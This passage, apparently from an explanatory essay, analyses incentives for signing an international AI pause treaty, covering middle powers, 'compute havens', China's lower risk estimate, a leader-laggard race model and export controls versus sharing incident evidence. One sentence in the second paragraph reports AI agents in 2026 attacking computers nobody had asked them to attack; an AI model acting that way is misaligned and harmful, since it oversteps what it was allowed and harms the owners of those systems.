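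The same reasoning gives a middle power little reason to sign. Portugal's signature would hardly change the chance of catastrophe. Portugal has good reason to campaign for a treaty, but it would probably sign for the access and security that Scher and colleagues propose, or to avoid sanctions. The signature of a country with large data centres would matter more, because outside the treaty that country could become what Belfield calls a "compute haven", where foreign companies go to avoid the rules.

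The New Indian Express objects that nobody can check these probabilities against experience, and that a large enough imagined disaster would justify almost any treaty. It adds that the people estimating the danger are the ones who want the pause. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't show that the danger is zero, which is hard to defend after AI agents in 2026 attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack.

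However, Chinese leaders seem to think the danger is much lower. Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies have too little computing power to expect runaway self-improvement soon, and that policymakers appear to agree. Policymakers worry more about deepfakes, chatbots that contradict the government's position on Taiwan, and social unrest. If Beijing thought a treaty would lower the risk by only one point, the package for accepting junior status would be worth 26, which is less than the 30 China would give up, so China would still refuse.

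Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, built a mathematical model of a race between a leader and a laggard. The New Indian Express summarises four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, both want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't make it stop.

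According to Chan, Chinese officials took the danger of AI cyberattacks more seriously after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Detailed evidence about dangerous incidents might therefore do more than tighter export controls to bring China into an agreement. In Amodei's September essay, The New Indian Express counted one sentence about sharing such evidence with Beijing and three paragraphs about chips.
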